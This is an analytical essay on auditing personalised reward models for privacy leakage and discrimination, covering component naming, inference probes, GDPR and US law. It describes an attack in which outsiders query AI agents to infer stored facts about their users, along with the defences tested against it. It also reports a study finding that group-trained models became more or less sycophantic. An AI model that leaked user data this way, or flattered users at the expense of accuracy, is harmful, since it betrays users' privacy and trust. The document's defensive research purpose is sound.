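Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use principal component analysis instead of an autoencoder. They subtract a language model's internal numbers for each rejected answer from those for the chosen answer, then find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a reward function, so they call the result a decomposed reward model. The analysis doesn't determine which end of each direction people prefer, so both ends need checking.

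Some directions matched recognisable qualities. In one small model, the best of the top 100 directions picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. Choosing the best of 100 inflates its score, but if all 100 had picked at random, the best would have reached only about 65% on a test of this size.

A match like this doesn't make humour the only correct name for the direction. Combinations of the decomposed directions, fitted to five examples of each of several preferences, were right 90% of the time, but combinations of random directions were right 85% of the time. The analysis also doesn't account for who made each choice. It finds the ways answers differ most, which need not be the ways raters disagree.

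#### Concept names depend on who wrote the examples

Another approach starts with a concept and checks whether a component matches it. The auditor has a language model write pairs of texts that differ only in, say, confidence, then averages the differences between their internal representations. The average is a "concept direction", which the auditor compares with the component.

Eldagla and colleagues found that such directions partly reflect the model that wrote the texts. They gave two language models identical prompts for six concepts and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions. For repetition it was −0.25, meaning the directions were partly opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct. Random error does not explain these differences, since directions from two halves of the same model's texts had similarities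 of 0.85 to 0.99.

This is a serious problem for weak matches. The similarities between these concepts and the reward model's shared scoring function were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08, and a match with "diversity" stopped being significant when the other model wrote the texts. Different concepts can also have nearly the same direction. "Safety" and "values" had a similarity of 0.98, so a component that matched one would match the other just as well. Eldagla and colleagues advise researchers either to name the model that wrote the texts or to average over several models. An auditor who wants to call a component religious should average over several models and include secular concepts that might match equally well.

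### Testing edited pairs

All these methods find features that correlate with a component's scores, but features often correlate with each other. An answer that mentions God may also be warmer and longer than one that doesn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed that such correlations can mislead a reward model. They trained one on answers whose truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.6. It predicted 68% of choices correctly on similar answers, but only 60% on answers where the correlation was negative.

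An auditor can separate these causes by changing only one feature of an answer. Suppose a user asks for advice after a death in the family. The auditor writes two versions of the same answer, one with a sentence suggesting prayer and the other with a sentence of the same length and warmth suggesting a walk with a friend. If component 1 scores the version with prayer 1.2 points higher, it predicts that its raters will choose that version 77% of the time. If the other components score the two versions about equally, and the pattern holds over a hundred such prompts, component 1 rewards religious suggestions. Several people or language models should write the edits, so that the result doesn't depend on one writer's idea of religious language.

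The auditor can also change the component's influence and check whether predictions change as its name implies. Wang and colleagues increased the weight of the component that best matched a given quality. In their modified mixture, giving that component all the weight corrected more than 60% of the predictions that had been wrong without it. But giving more weight to randomly chosen components also changed many predictions, so the auditor needs to test a random component as a control.

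Edited pairs show what the component rewards. To find out whether groups X and Y differ in that preference, the auditor also has to show the pairs to members of both groups, recruited at the same time and in the same way. If both groups are equally likely to choose the version that suggests prayer, a preference for religious suggestions does not explain why group X is over-represented in component 1.

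### When the explanation is itself a proxy

A component that tracks a preference for religious framing may also track religion, because the preference may itself be a proxy for religion. A developer who responds to an audit by saying that the component tracks only the preference hasn't ruled this out.

Suppose 20% of raters belong to a religious minority, and that 60% of its members but only 15% of other raters prefer religious framing. Out of every 100 raters, 12 members and 12 non-members have the preference, so a person who has it has a 50% chance of belonging to the minority. A component that tracks this preference therefore recovers information about religion, even if an auditor can explain it as a preference for religious framing. But half the people with the preference don't belong to the minority, so the company would be wrong to treat the preference as a record of their religion.

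A feature's name does not reliably show whether it is a proxy for a protected attribute. A preference for short answers would be a proxy for birthplace if the pattern that Findeis and colleagues suggested is real, while a preference for religious framing would not be a proxy for religion if people of every religion and none were equally likely to have it. To check a named preference, an auditor should train three probes to predict the protected attribute: one on that preference alone, one on the whole user vector, and one on the vector with that preference removed. If the first does about as well as the second and the third does no better than chance, the named preference accounts for the association. If the third still predicts the attribute, the named preference does not fully explain the association, and deleting it would leave part of the proxy in place.

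## Judging and reducing the privacy risk

Even if a component tracks only a taste for religious framing, someone who sees a person's user vector may be able to infer that person's religion. How serious this is depends on who can see the vector or its effects, and on what else they know.

In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) distinguish what a personalised system infers about a user from what other people can learn by watching the system behave. They add that details that look harmless individually can be revealing together. An auditor should therefore consider separately what staff, business partners and outsiders could learn.

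### Staff with the user vectors

Staff are in the best position to infer a protected attribute, because they can train a probe directly on the vectors. No one has directly tested this on reward models.

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that the codewords their reward model uses to describe people may encode political beliefs, health or socioeconomic status, but they did not test this. The model describes each person with entries from a shared list of learned codewords. For PRISM participants absent from the training data, it correctly predicted 60.2% of choices, against 56.6% for an ordinary reward model. With a larger language model, the figures were 58.5% and 57.1%, a gap within the margin of error. If the gain is real, the codewords hold some information about people's tastes.

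Partway through training, most pairs among 45 randomly chosen users had almost no codewords in common. Codeword sets this distinctive might let someone match one person's records across two datasets, though this too is untested.

Even a weak probe can do damage when someone applies it to many people. Suppose a company has a million users, 3% of whom belong to a religious minority, and an employee lists the 10,000 users whom a probe rates as most likely to be members. If the probe has an AUC of 0.60 and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, about 700 people on the list will be members, compared with 300 on a random list. With an AUC of 0.82, the figure for distinguishing Christians from Muslims by their Facebook Likes, the list will include about 3,600 members. Most people on either of the probe's lists don't belong to the minority, but they could suffer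 too if somebody used the list to decide whom to investigate or exclude.

### A partner who receives embeddings

The strongest evidence about shared embeddings comes from medicine. Some hospitals share embeddings, the numbers that an image model computes from each X-ray, instead of the X-rays themselves, so that partners can train a model to detect a particular disease. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital to test what else a partner could learn from the embeddings. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

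The imagined attacker is a partner hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes. A classifier trained on the embeddings of roughly 2,800 labelled X-rays detected tubes in other patients with an AUC of 0.93. It did so partly by recognising collapsed lungs, which most of the patients with tubes had. But the AUC was still 0.87 when the researchers compared only patients with the same diagnosis.

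The study shows that the most worrying partner is one that already holds labels, such as a survey company that knows the religion of some of the same people. It doesn't show how well such a partner would do with user vectors. A user vector may have 20 numbers or fewer, compared with 768 in each of the study's embeddings, and a choice between two answers doesn't directly show a person's religion the way an X-ray shows a chest tube.

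### An outsider who sees only what the system does

Outsiders never see the user vector, but they may see how it changes a system's behaviour. This is mainly a risk with AI agents that deal with other people on their user's behalf, for example by booking restaurants or arranging meetings, since an ordinary chatbot's replies normally go only to the user.

In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues tested whether a business or colleague who corresponds with an agent could work out what it has stored about its user. The attacker could send only ordinary requests and could not ask about the agent's memory. Their method, UMPeek, looks at the choices a request leaves open. If an agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, and later picks vegetarian catering for a different event, its user is probably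 vegetarian.

The researchers ran almost 49,000 attacks across four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests per attack. They scored the attacks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the attacker's claims that were right with the share of the relevant stored facts that the attacker found. The UMPeek attack method scored 0.62, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.10.

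On a smaller test set, the text of the agent's first reply revealed almost nothing, with an F1 of 0.003. A fixed list of about 15 follow-up requests raised the score to 0.28, and choosing each request based on the earlier replies raised it to 0.65. An auditor who checks replies one at a time would miss most of this leakage.

Commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0 also leaked stored facts. With at most three requests per attack, UMPeek's average F1 was 0.50, against 0.18 for the best competing attack, although the margins of error overlapped on Google's service. The researchers used synthetic users, tested only 20 stored facts per service, and included only facts they confirmed the service remembered. The result therefore doesn't show how much these services would leak about a typical user.

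There are also reasons to expect less leakage from a preference model. The paper's examples of recovered facts are tastes, such as travel photography, not protected attributes. The agents' memories could contain specific facts, while a user vector is a few numbers that might only make replies shorter or more formal. A system's behaviour can also reveal much less than its vectors contain, as with the film recommender described earlier.

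### Paid annotators and ordinary users

| Who might learn something | About a paid annotator | About an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A vector based on up to thousands of choices, mostly on assigned prompts | A vector based on choices made over months or years, often on the user's own prompts |
| Partner | Whatever is in shared rating data that links each person's choices | Whatever is in vectors or histories that the company shares |
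| Outsider | Usually nothing, because the finished chatbot isn't personalised to annotators | Whatever an agent's choices reveal to the people it deals with |

A developer can usually delete annotators' vectors after training because the finished product doesn't need them, but users' vectors have to exist in some form for as long as the company personalises its answers.

Annotators face a separate privacy risk from the agencies that recruit them. An agency that recruits people by age, ethnicity or education already has their names and the labels needed to train a probe. If it can also get the user vectors, it can infer an attribute for people who never disclosed it. An auditor should therefore ask what the developer sends back to the agency.

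### Is an unnamed cluster number sensitive data?

The GDPR's rule on special categories of data applies to data that "reveal" a trait such as religion. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, interpreted this rule broadly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court therefore held that publishing the names counted as processing special category data. It reasoned that the GDPR would otherwise fail to protect people against indirect disclosure.

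Suppose a company has recorded that a user belongs to cluster 7. Members of a religious minority are over-represented in that cluster, but nobody at the company has checked for this.

The case for treating the number as sensitive is that the Court asked what someone *could* deduce from the data, and has since gone further in two rulings described by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned visits to websites and apps, the Court held that data can be sensitive even if the company doesn't want to learn the trait and even if the conclusion is wrong. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only products are health data, although the buyer may be ordering for someone else. Baker McKenzie concludes that it is also irrelevant how likely anyone is to make the deduction. On that reading, it doesn't matter that nobody has looked into cluster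 7, or that most of its members may not belong to the minority. For machine learning, *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, similarly advises that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough and that companies must also check for proxies.

One argument against is that the Court's decision in C-184/20 was about publishing names on the internet, where anybody could draw the conclusion from general knowledge. A reader can learn nothing from a cluster number without labels and a statistical analysis, which the company may not have. The law firm Covington suggests on its blog, Inside Privacy, that a company could argue that data don't reveal a sensitive trait if it keeps the data private and forbids staff to make inferences, but calls this uncertain. It also points to European guidelines under which video footage is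 special category data only if someone uses it to deduce such data. Another objection is that almost any personal data correlate slightly with religion or ethnicity, so if every correlation counted, a preference for short answers could need the same protection as a medical record.

The three rulings concerned data whose meaning linked it to the trait (a partner's name, a visit to a religious website, a medicine), not statistical clusters. This difference gives the company a reasonable argument that its clusters are not sensitive data, as long as their association with the trait is unknown or weak. The argument becomes much harder to make once an audit has shown that cluster 7 predicts religion, because the company then has both the number and the knowledge needed to interpret it. A company might conclude that it is safer not to look, but a court could well reject an argument that rewards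 ignorance. The prudent course is to treat clusters with a strong, confirmed association as sensitive data and to document why any others are not.

If the number is sensitive, the company can use it for personalisation only under an exception such as explicit consent. Article 4a, which permits some processing to detect bias, wouldn't cover personalisation. Reusing the vectors for advertising would be harder still. Baker McKenzie notes that the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, with no exemptions.

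#### Pending changes to the GDPR

Pending amendments may change the GDPR, but none is law yet. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

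That position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A narrower definition might have allowed a partner to treat user vectors without names as anonymous. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) criticises the member states for opening personal data to AI training and weakening privacy.

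The European Parliament's position is less clear. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS website that scores them on privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated page by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in the Parliament paused after a split in its largest group. Parliament and Council have to agree on a text before anything changes, so C-184/20 still applies.

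#### American state laws

American privacy law varies by state, and the purpose of an inference often matters more than it does in the EU. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if they are drawn to create a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics, and a user vector reasonably fits that description. The act has a stricter category for sensitive information, which covers information that reveals race, religion and some other traits, but not politics. People can limit how a business uses this sensitive information only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them.

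Colorado's privacy rules, in force since 2023, generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which are inferences a company uses to indicate race, religion, health or a few other traits. An unnamed cluster number would probably fall outside that definition until somebody used it to indicate one of those traits. California's privacy act covers workers as well as customers, but Colorado's excludes people acting in an employment context, so it may not protect paid annotators. States amend these laws often, so an auditor should check the current text.

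### Discarding, moving or coarsening the vectors

Replacing a long chat history with a short user vector, which companies sometimes present as a privacy measure in itself, protects the wording of the chats better than their meaning. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which storing a summary of key facts instead of the full text made verbatim extraction of planted secrets 64–76% less successful, while preserving almost all the benefit of personalisation. Information that is still useful for personalisation can still affect the agent's choices, and UMPeek relies on those choices.

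**Discarding rater identifiers.** If a developer never records which choices came from the same person, it can't compute a user vector for anyone in the training data. This is the most complete protection for paid annotators, but it rules out training methods that need linked choices. Discarding the identifiers after training is weaker, because anyone with the trained components can recompute the vector if another record still links a person's choices. People who write their own prompts may also be recognisable from their style or from details they mention, so removing the identifiers doesn't reliably unlink their choices. A company also can't discard the identifiers of users whose answers it wants to personalise.

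**Keeping vectors on the user's device.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that personal parameters could stay on the device while the company trains only the shared parts of the model. The company could send several candidate replies and let the phone pick one. Staff and partners would then have no central table of vectors to search. But if the phone reports which reply it picked, the company can rebuild the vector from those reports. Sending model updates instead of choices can also reveal attributes. Storing the vector on the device doesn't limit what outsiders can learn from the agent's choices, because the agent makes the same choices wherever its vector is stored.

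**Using coarser clusters.** Merging clusters can't increase the information that a cluster label carries about religion, but it may reduce that information only slightly. In the earlier example of 400 raters, component 1 leaned towards group X and components 2 and 3 towards group Y. Merging components 2 and 3 lowers Cramér's V only from 0.32 to 0.31, and everyone in component 1 remains as exposed as before. Merging components 1 and 2 instead lowers it to 0.06, because their opposite leanings largely cancel out.

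A developer needs attribute labels to know which clusters to merge, and the merger that best protects privacy may remove the distinction that made personalisation useful. A minimum cluster size doesn't solve the problem either. If 95% of a cluster of 10,000 people share a religion, anyone who knows this and knows that a person is in the cluster can infer that person's probable religion.

### Filtering what an agent does

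None of these measures is aimed at outsiders, so Li and colleagues also tested three defences that act on an agent's behaviour. One checks whether each response is appropriate to disclose, and another assesses what the person making the request could infer from it. Responses that looked harmless individually could still add to the evidence, and after 16 follow-up requests UMPeek recovered about 65% as much under the first defence, and about 90% as much under the second, as it did with no defence.

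The third defence compares each personalised choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withholds choices once the differences reveal too much. It reduced UMPeek's average F1 from roughly 0.49 to 0.19. But it also made the agents worse at their tasks, and no setting both stopped the leakage and matched the performance of an undefended agent. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the differences that reveal private information about the user are often the ones that make the agent helpful.

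### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness to a computation so that no one person's data can change the result much. At the level of the user, it requires that for any possible result,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the person's data)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a person took part in training can't become more than 73% sure by studying the trained model.

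An auditor should check that the guarantee covers all of a person's choices, not just one. If ε is 0.1 for a single comparison, it can add up to 5 for a person who made 50. The odds could then change by a factor of 148, which is hardly any protection.

Even a strong guarantee doesn't prevent inferences from patterns in the population. In the earlier example, half the people who like religious framing belong to a religious minority. If a model trained with differential privacy shows this pattern, anyone who learns that a new user likes religious framing can infer a 50% chance that the user belongs to the minority, even though the user contributed nothing to the training data. He and colleagues point out that differential privacy is designed to permit such inferences. It limits what a person's participation reveals about them, and this pattern would exist without their data.

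The differential privacy guarantee also applies only to the step that used it. A developer can train the shared components with differential privacy, but a user vector has to depend on that user's choices to be useful. Salha-Galvan and Xu make the same point about profiles and memories that a system adds after training, and warn against treating "the model is differentially private" as meaning "the system protects the user's privacy".

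Protecting the vector itself requires *local* differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's vector before the company receives it. In the same example, the minority makes up 20% of people, and 60% of its members but only 15% of others like religious framing. If the company stores each person's true yes-or-no answer about this preference, a "yes" implies the same 50% chance that the person belongs to the minority. If the phone instead reports the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 1, a "yes" implies only a 29% chance. However, the company then stores the wrong preference for 27% of its users.

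### What a useful vector has to reveal

An accurate record of someone's preference for religious framing reveals something about their religion, and no technique can prevent that. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what a task's correct answer reveals by itself. The only way to reduce this leakage is to make the output less accurate.

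Some researchers had hoped to reveal only this much, an aim known as least-privilege learning. Stadler and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the input never makes the correct answer completely certain, which is a fairly realistic condition. Preference data probably meet it, since people sometimes contradict themselves.

Their result compares two gains in prediction accuracy. The first is how much the vector improves guesses about the task. If someone can predict a user's choice 50% of the time without the vector and 75% of the time with it, accuracy has risen by a factor of 1.5. The second is how much the vector improves guesses about some other attribute for someone who already knows the user's choice. The theorem implies that, in this example, the second gain must be at least a factor of 1.5 for at least one attribute. A more useful vector therefore has to leak more about at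 least one attribute.

The attribute that leaks could be an odd combination of facts about the input that nobody would consider sensitive, so the theorem doesn't prove that every useful user vector reveals a protected attribute such as religion. It does mean that a developer can't promise that a vector reveals only preferences. Stadler and colleagues also proved that local differential privacy limits this leakage, but a vector protected that way has the same limit on its usefulness.

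### Adversarial training and concept erasure

Adversarial training is meant to hide one chosen attribute. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the vectors, while the main model learns both to do its task and to make those predictions fail. The developer needs attribute labels for at least some people, and the protection may not hold against a different classifier or for new users.

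Hiding one attribute can also expose another. Stadler and colleagues trained models for 12 tasks, such as recognising smiling, on a dataset of 13,143 face photographs. For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most and retrained the model to hide it. That attribute then leaked less, but in every case the leakage of another attribute exceeded the model's usefulness for its own task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. An auditor should therefore retest every protected attribute after a developer hides one.

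Concept erasure edits vectors after training, so it doesn't require retraining. LEACE, a widely used method, changes the vectors as little as possible while making the average vector the same for both groups. A linear probe trained on the altered vectors can then predict the group no better than chance on the data used to fit LEACE, but nonlinear probes may still succeed.

In November 2026, He and colleagues identified a different problem, which arises when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose one score in a user vector averages 1 for people who like religious framing and 0 for everyone else. With the earlier figures, it averages 0.60 for the minority and 0.15 for other users. To equalise these two group averages while keeping the one-point difference between people who do and don't like religious framing, the eraser has to lower the minority's scores by 0.45 relative to everyone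 else's. It can do this using other numbers in the vector that carry information about the group. But then, among people who like religious framing, members of the minority score lower than non-members, so the score reveals their group to anyone who knows their preference. The eraser could avoid this by deleting the score's information about the preference, but that would make the score useless.

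He and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to linear methods in general. If the task and the attribute are associated, and the erased vectors still carry a linear signal about the task, then some linear signal about the attribute must remain among people with the same task label, which they call conditional leakage.

The X-ray experiment shows how easily an audit can miss a privacy leak. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it still had an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87 before erasure. A purely linear attacker reached 0.61. Two other results might suggest that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. A linear probe tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees, and a stronger attack on new patients had an AUC of 0.80, below the 0.89 possible from the diagnosis alone.

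The researchers also found conditional leakage in face photographs. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, the average AUC among people with the same task label was between 0.86 and 0.90 after erasure. Most of that leakage comes from the known weakness of linear erasers against nonlinear classifiers, since a linear attacker using one of the models reached only 0.58. The conflict between task and attribute matters most when the two are strongly associated, as they were in the hospital data.

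Erasure also made linear models worse at detecting a collapsed lung, lowering their AUC from 0.91 to 0.73. He and colleagues developed a variant of LEACE that equalises the group averages separately among patients with and without the disease, which brought the AUC back up to 0.87. Conditional leakage stayed about the same, so the variant improved usefulness but not privacy. Another published method, designed to remove protected information from medical embeddings, increased leakage, raising a nonlinear attacker's AUC within diagnoses by between 0.07 and 0.14 compared with doing nothing.

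An auditor of a preference model can apply the same test. The auditor first calculates the AUC that someone could reach from the preference alone, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of the two groups that have the preference. If those shares are 60% and 15%, this AUC is 0.725. If a probe on the erased vectors scores higher, the vectors reveal more than the preference. If it scores lower, such as 0.70, the result is inconclusive, and the auditor should run a nonlinear probe separately among people who like religious framing and people who don't.

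If that probe succeeds, stronger linear erasure is unlikely to help, and removing more of the vector may make the chatbot serve minorities worse. Against attackers who can use nonlinear methods, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each task group, which they have not developed, or controls outside the vectors, such as access restrictions and contracts that limit what partners may do with the data.

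## Judging and reducing the discrimination risk

Restricting access to user vectors doesn't change how a chatbot treats the people they describe. Components can cause a gap in service between two groups if the chatbot uses each person's components to answer that person, the components differ in quality or content, and the groups are spread differently across the components.

### From component to harm

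The gap in average quality between groups X and Y is

gap = Σ (share of X in k − share of Y in k) × quality of k

where the sum runs over the components k. Quality can be any score the auditor can justify, such as the share of factual questions that the chatbot answers correctly. Suppose the three components in the example of 400 raters answer correctly 80%, 70% and 75% of the time:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
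|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | |
| Share of group X | 55% | 25% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of group Y | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Difference × quality | +0.2400 | −0.1750 | −0.0375 | 0.0275 |

Group X gets an average quality of 0.765 and group Y gets 0.7375. The best and worst components are ten points apart, but the groups are only 2.75 points apart, because a quarter of X is in the worst component and a quarter of Y is in the best. The groups would be ten points apart only if all of X were in component 1 and all of Y in component 2.

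An auditor can calculate an upper limit on the gap between groups X and Y before measuring each component precisely. To spread X across the components in the same way as Y, 30% of X's members would have to move to a different component. The gap therefore can't exceed 30% of the difference between the best and worst components, which here is 3 points.

A gap of 2.75 points hardly matters for film suggestions. But if a million people in each group ask whether two medicines are safe together, 27,500 more people in group Y than in group X will get a wrong answer. Even a smaller gap can matter when mistakes are rare and serious. If the components were right 99%, 97% and 98% of the time, the gap would be only 0.55 points, but members of Y would get wrong answers about a third more often than members of X (2.25% against 1.7%).

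The formula assumes that a component serves everyone in it equally well. If component 1 were right 80% of the time for X but only 74% for Y, the gap would grow by 1.5 points, so the auditor should measure quality separately for each group. The auditor should also calculate the gap for each topic, because a component that is better at health questions and worse at coding can look average overall. Two components might also give equally accurate career advice that differs in content, with one suggesting nursing and the other engineering.

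When a model blends components, no one belongs to just one component, so the auditor can skip the formula and compare the average quality of the replies each group receives.

### Experiments on unequal treatment

Several experiments from 2026 tested parts of this path. They show that the individual steps can happen, but none used a reward model with several components, so they don't show how large the gap would be in such a model.

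#### Systems that see only behaviour

A system can route people to a style of answer without knowing who they are. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) simulated users who wrote in different styles and randomly assigned each type of user a preferred style of answer, so that stereotypes were no help. A classifier read two turns of a user's conversation and chose an instruction such as "be persuasive". With the larger of two language models, the personalised answer was better than the generic one for 1.79 users for every user for whom it was worse, so about 36% of the users for whom it made a difference got a worse answer. If a classifier like this makes more mistakes with one group, that group will get worse service even when all the components are equally good.

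A preference for certain content can by itself disadvantage a group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly pick 10 posts to recommend from sets of 100. The data was 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had stated their demographics in a survey. When the models saw only the text, the share of posts by users aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The share by Black users was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model.

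Topic helps explain the age difference. All three models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. The gap formula applies here, with topics in place of components and the chance of selection in place of quality. Adjusting for topic, length, tone and the other features the researchers measured shrank the typical demographic association by about a third, but most associations remained statistically significant.

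Giving the models each author's demographics, in addition to the text and popularity figures, changed little. The developer's request mattered much more. The advantage for male authors was close to zero when the models selected popular posts and 11.5 points when they selected controversial ones. These effects fall on authors competing for attention, not users receiving answers, so their sizes don't carry over to a chatbot.

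Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when users imply their identity without stating it. They compared the five films that models recommended after conversations that differed only in cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Each of the five models tested changed its recommendations significantly for four to seven of the nine types of cue. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected every model, while cues associated with white users affected none. Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased the stereotyping. Different film suggestions are a minor harm, but users cannot see that a cue changed them.

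#### Systems that use stated identity

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a profile of the user that included age, gender, health and economic status. They combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice and listed the options that would be useful to each person. Without a profile, the models mentioned 71% to 87% of the useful options. Adding a profile lowered this share by 27 to 53 percentage points. The options the models left out varied with gender, age and physical health.

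Giving the models past conversations instead of a profile also reduced the share for all 13, though by only one percentage point for the least affected model. Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information helped little. For GPT-5.4-mini with both profile and conversations, this raised the share from 39% to 45%, still far below the 87% without personalisation. A language model decided which options were useful, and human checkers agreed with it about 84% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the falls are too large for judging errors to explain them all.

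Users can easily miss this kind of omission. Someone who gets four good suggestions has no reason to suspect that the chatbot would have given someone else eight.

In another experiment on differences between components, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four language models on the survey answers of 13 American demographic groups. They used stated identity to choose the training data but gave the copies no identity information during testing. Groups they compared with each other had equal amounts of training data, yet some gained more than others. The models already matched Democrats' opinions better than Republicans', and training roughly doubled that gap.

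Training also changed the copies' sycophancy, or how readily they agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers showed them Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Copies trained on Republicans' answers affirmed the posters less than the original models did, while most copies trained on Democrats' answers affirmed them more. But the Democratic copies were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Averaging the measures would have made 9 of 52 copies look unchanged, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation. An auditor who uses one quality score per component could miss changes in the same way.

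#### Testing a deployed chatbot

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, point out that most bias tests examine what a model writes about other people, not how it treats the person asking. They distinguish three kinds of signal about a user: names and similar markers, writing style, and stated identity. In their method, the auditor chooses the measures in advance, then keeps the request the same while varying one signal or a combination. When they tested three models with Chilean names, the wording, tone and content of the answers varied with the name, most consistently in questions about employment.

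A preference model also uses the user's past choices as a signal. An auditor could test the effect of these choices by giving one account the choice history of a real rater from group X and another account that of a real rater from group Y, submitting the same question from both, and repeating this for many pairs of raters. This would measure the difference users experience, regardless of what the components look like inside.

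### What discrimination law prohibits

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and a company can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

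A company that inferred users' religion and used it to choose their components would risk direct discrimination. Sorting users by their taste in answers would more likely be indirect discrimination, if it disadvantaged a group at all. The boundary isn't always clear, because the EU's Court of Justice also treats the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if the criterion is inseparable from the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. Component 1 in the example is far from inseparable from group membership, since 31% of its raters belong to group Y.

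People whom a component wrongly groups with a minority may also have a claim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at ordinary height elsewhere. A local shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the Court held that EU law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

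EU discrimination law applies to more settings for some characteristics than for others. The race directive covers jobs, housing and services offered to the public, which probably include chatbots. The directive on religion, age, disability and sexual orientation covers only employment and training, although many national laws go further.

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy for a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer defending such a practice must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and can still lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

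An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close employment complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding.

But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, still prohibits disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does too. So workers and tenants can still sue, even if the government won't sue on their behalf.

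State laws still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and mention proxies. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact extend to housing, credit and services open to the public. The federal government has opposed some state AI laws, so an auditor should check which are still in force.

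In the United States, the legal risk depends heavily on how a component is used. A component that affects which job applicants a recruiter sees could plausibly lead to a lawsuit, but if it only makes recipes slightly less helpful for one group, it is probably legal under federal law unless the company intended the difference.

### Facebook's ethnic affinities

The closest precedent for inferred groups is a set of advertising categories that Facebook called "ethnic affinities". Facebook sorted Americans into categories such as African American and Hispanic based on the pages they liked and other activity, without asking their race. Advertisers could include or exclude each category. Facebook maintained that an affinity was not the same as an ethnicity.

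In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought a housing advert that excluded users with African American, Asian American and Hispanic affinities. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The company promised to block such adverts, but ProPublica bought more of them a year later.

Civil rights groups sued, and Facebook settled in March 2019. It agreed to set up a separate system for housing, job and credit adverts, in which advertisers could not target people by age, gender, ZIP code or categories related to protected characteristics.

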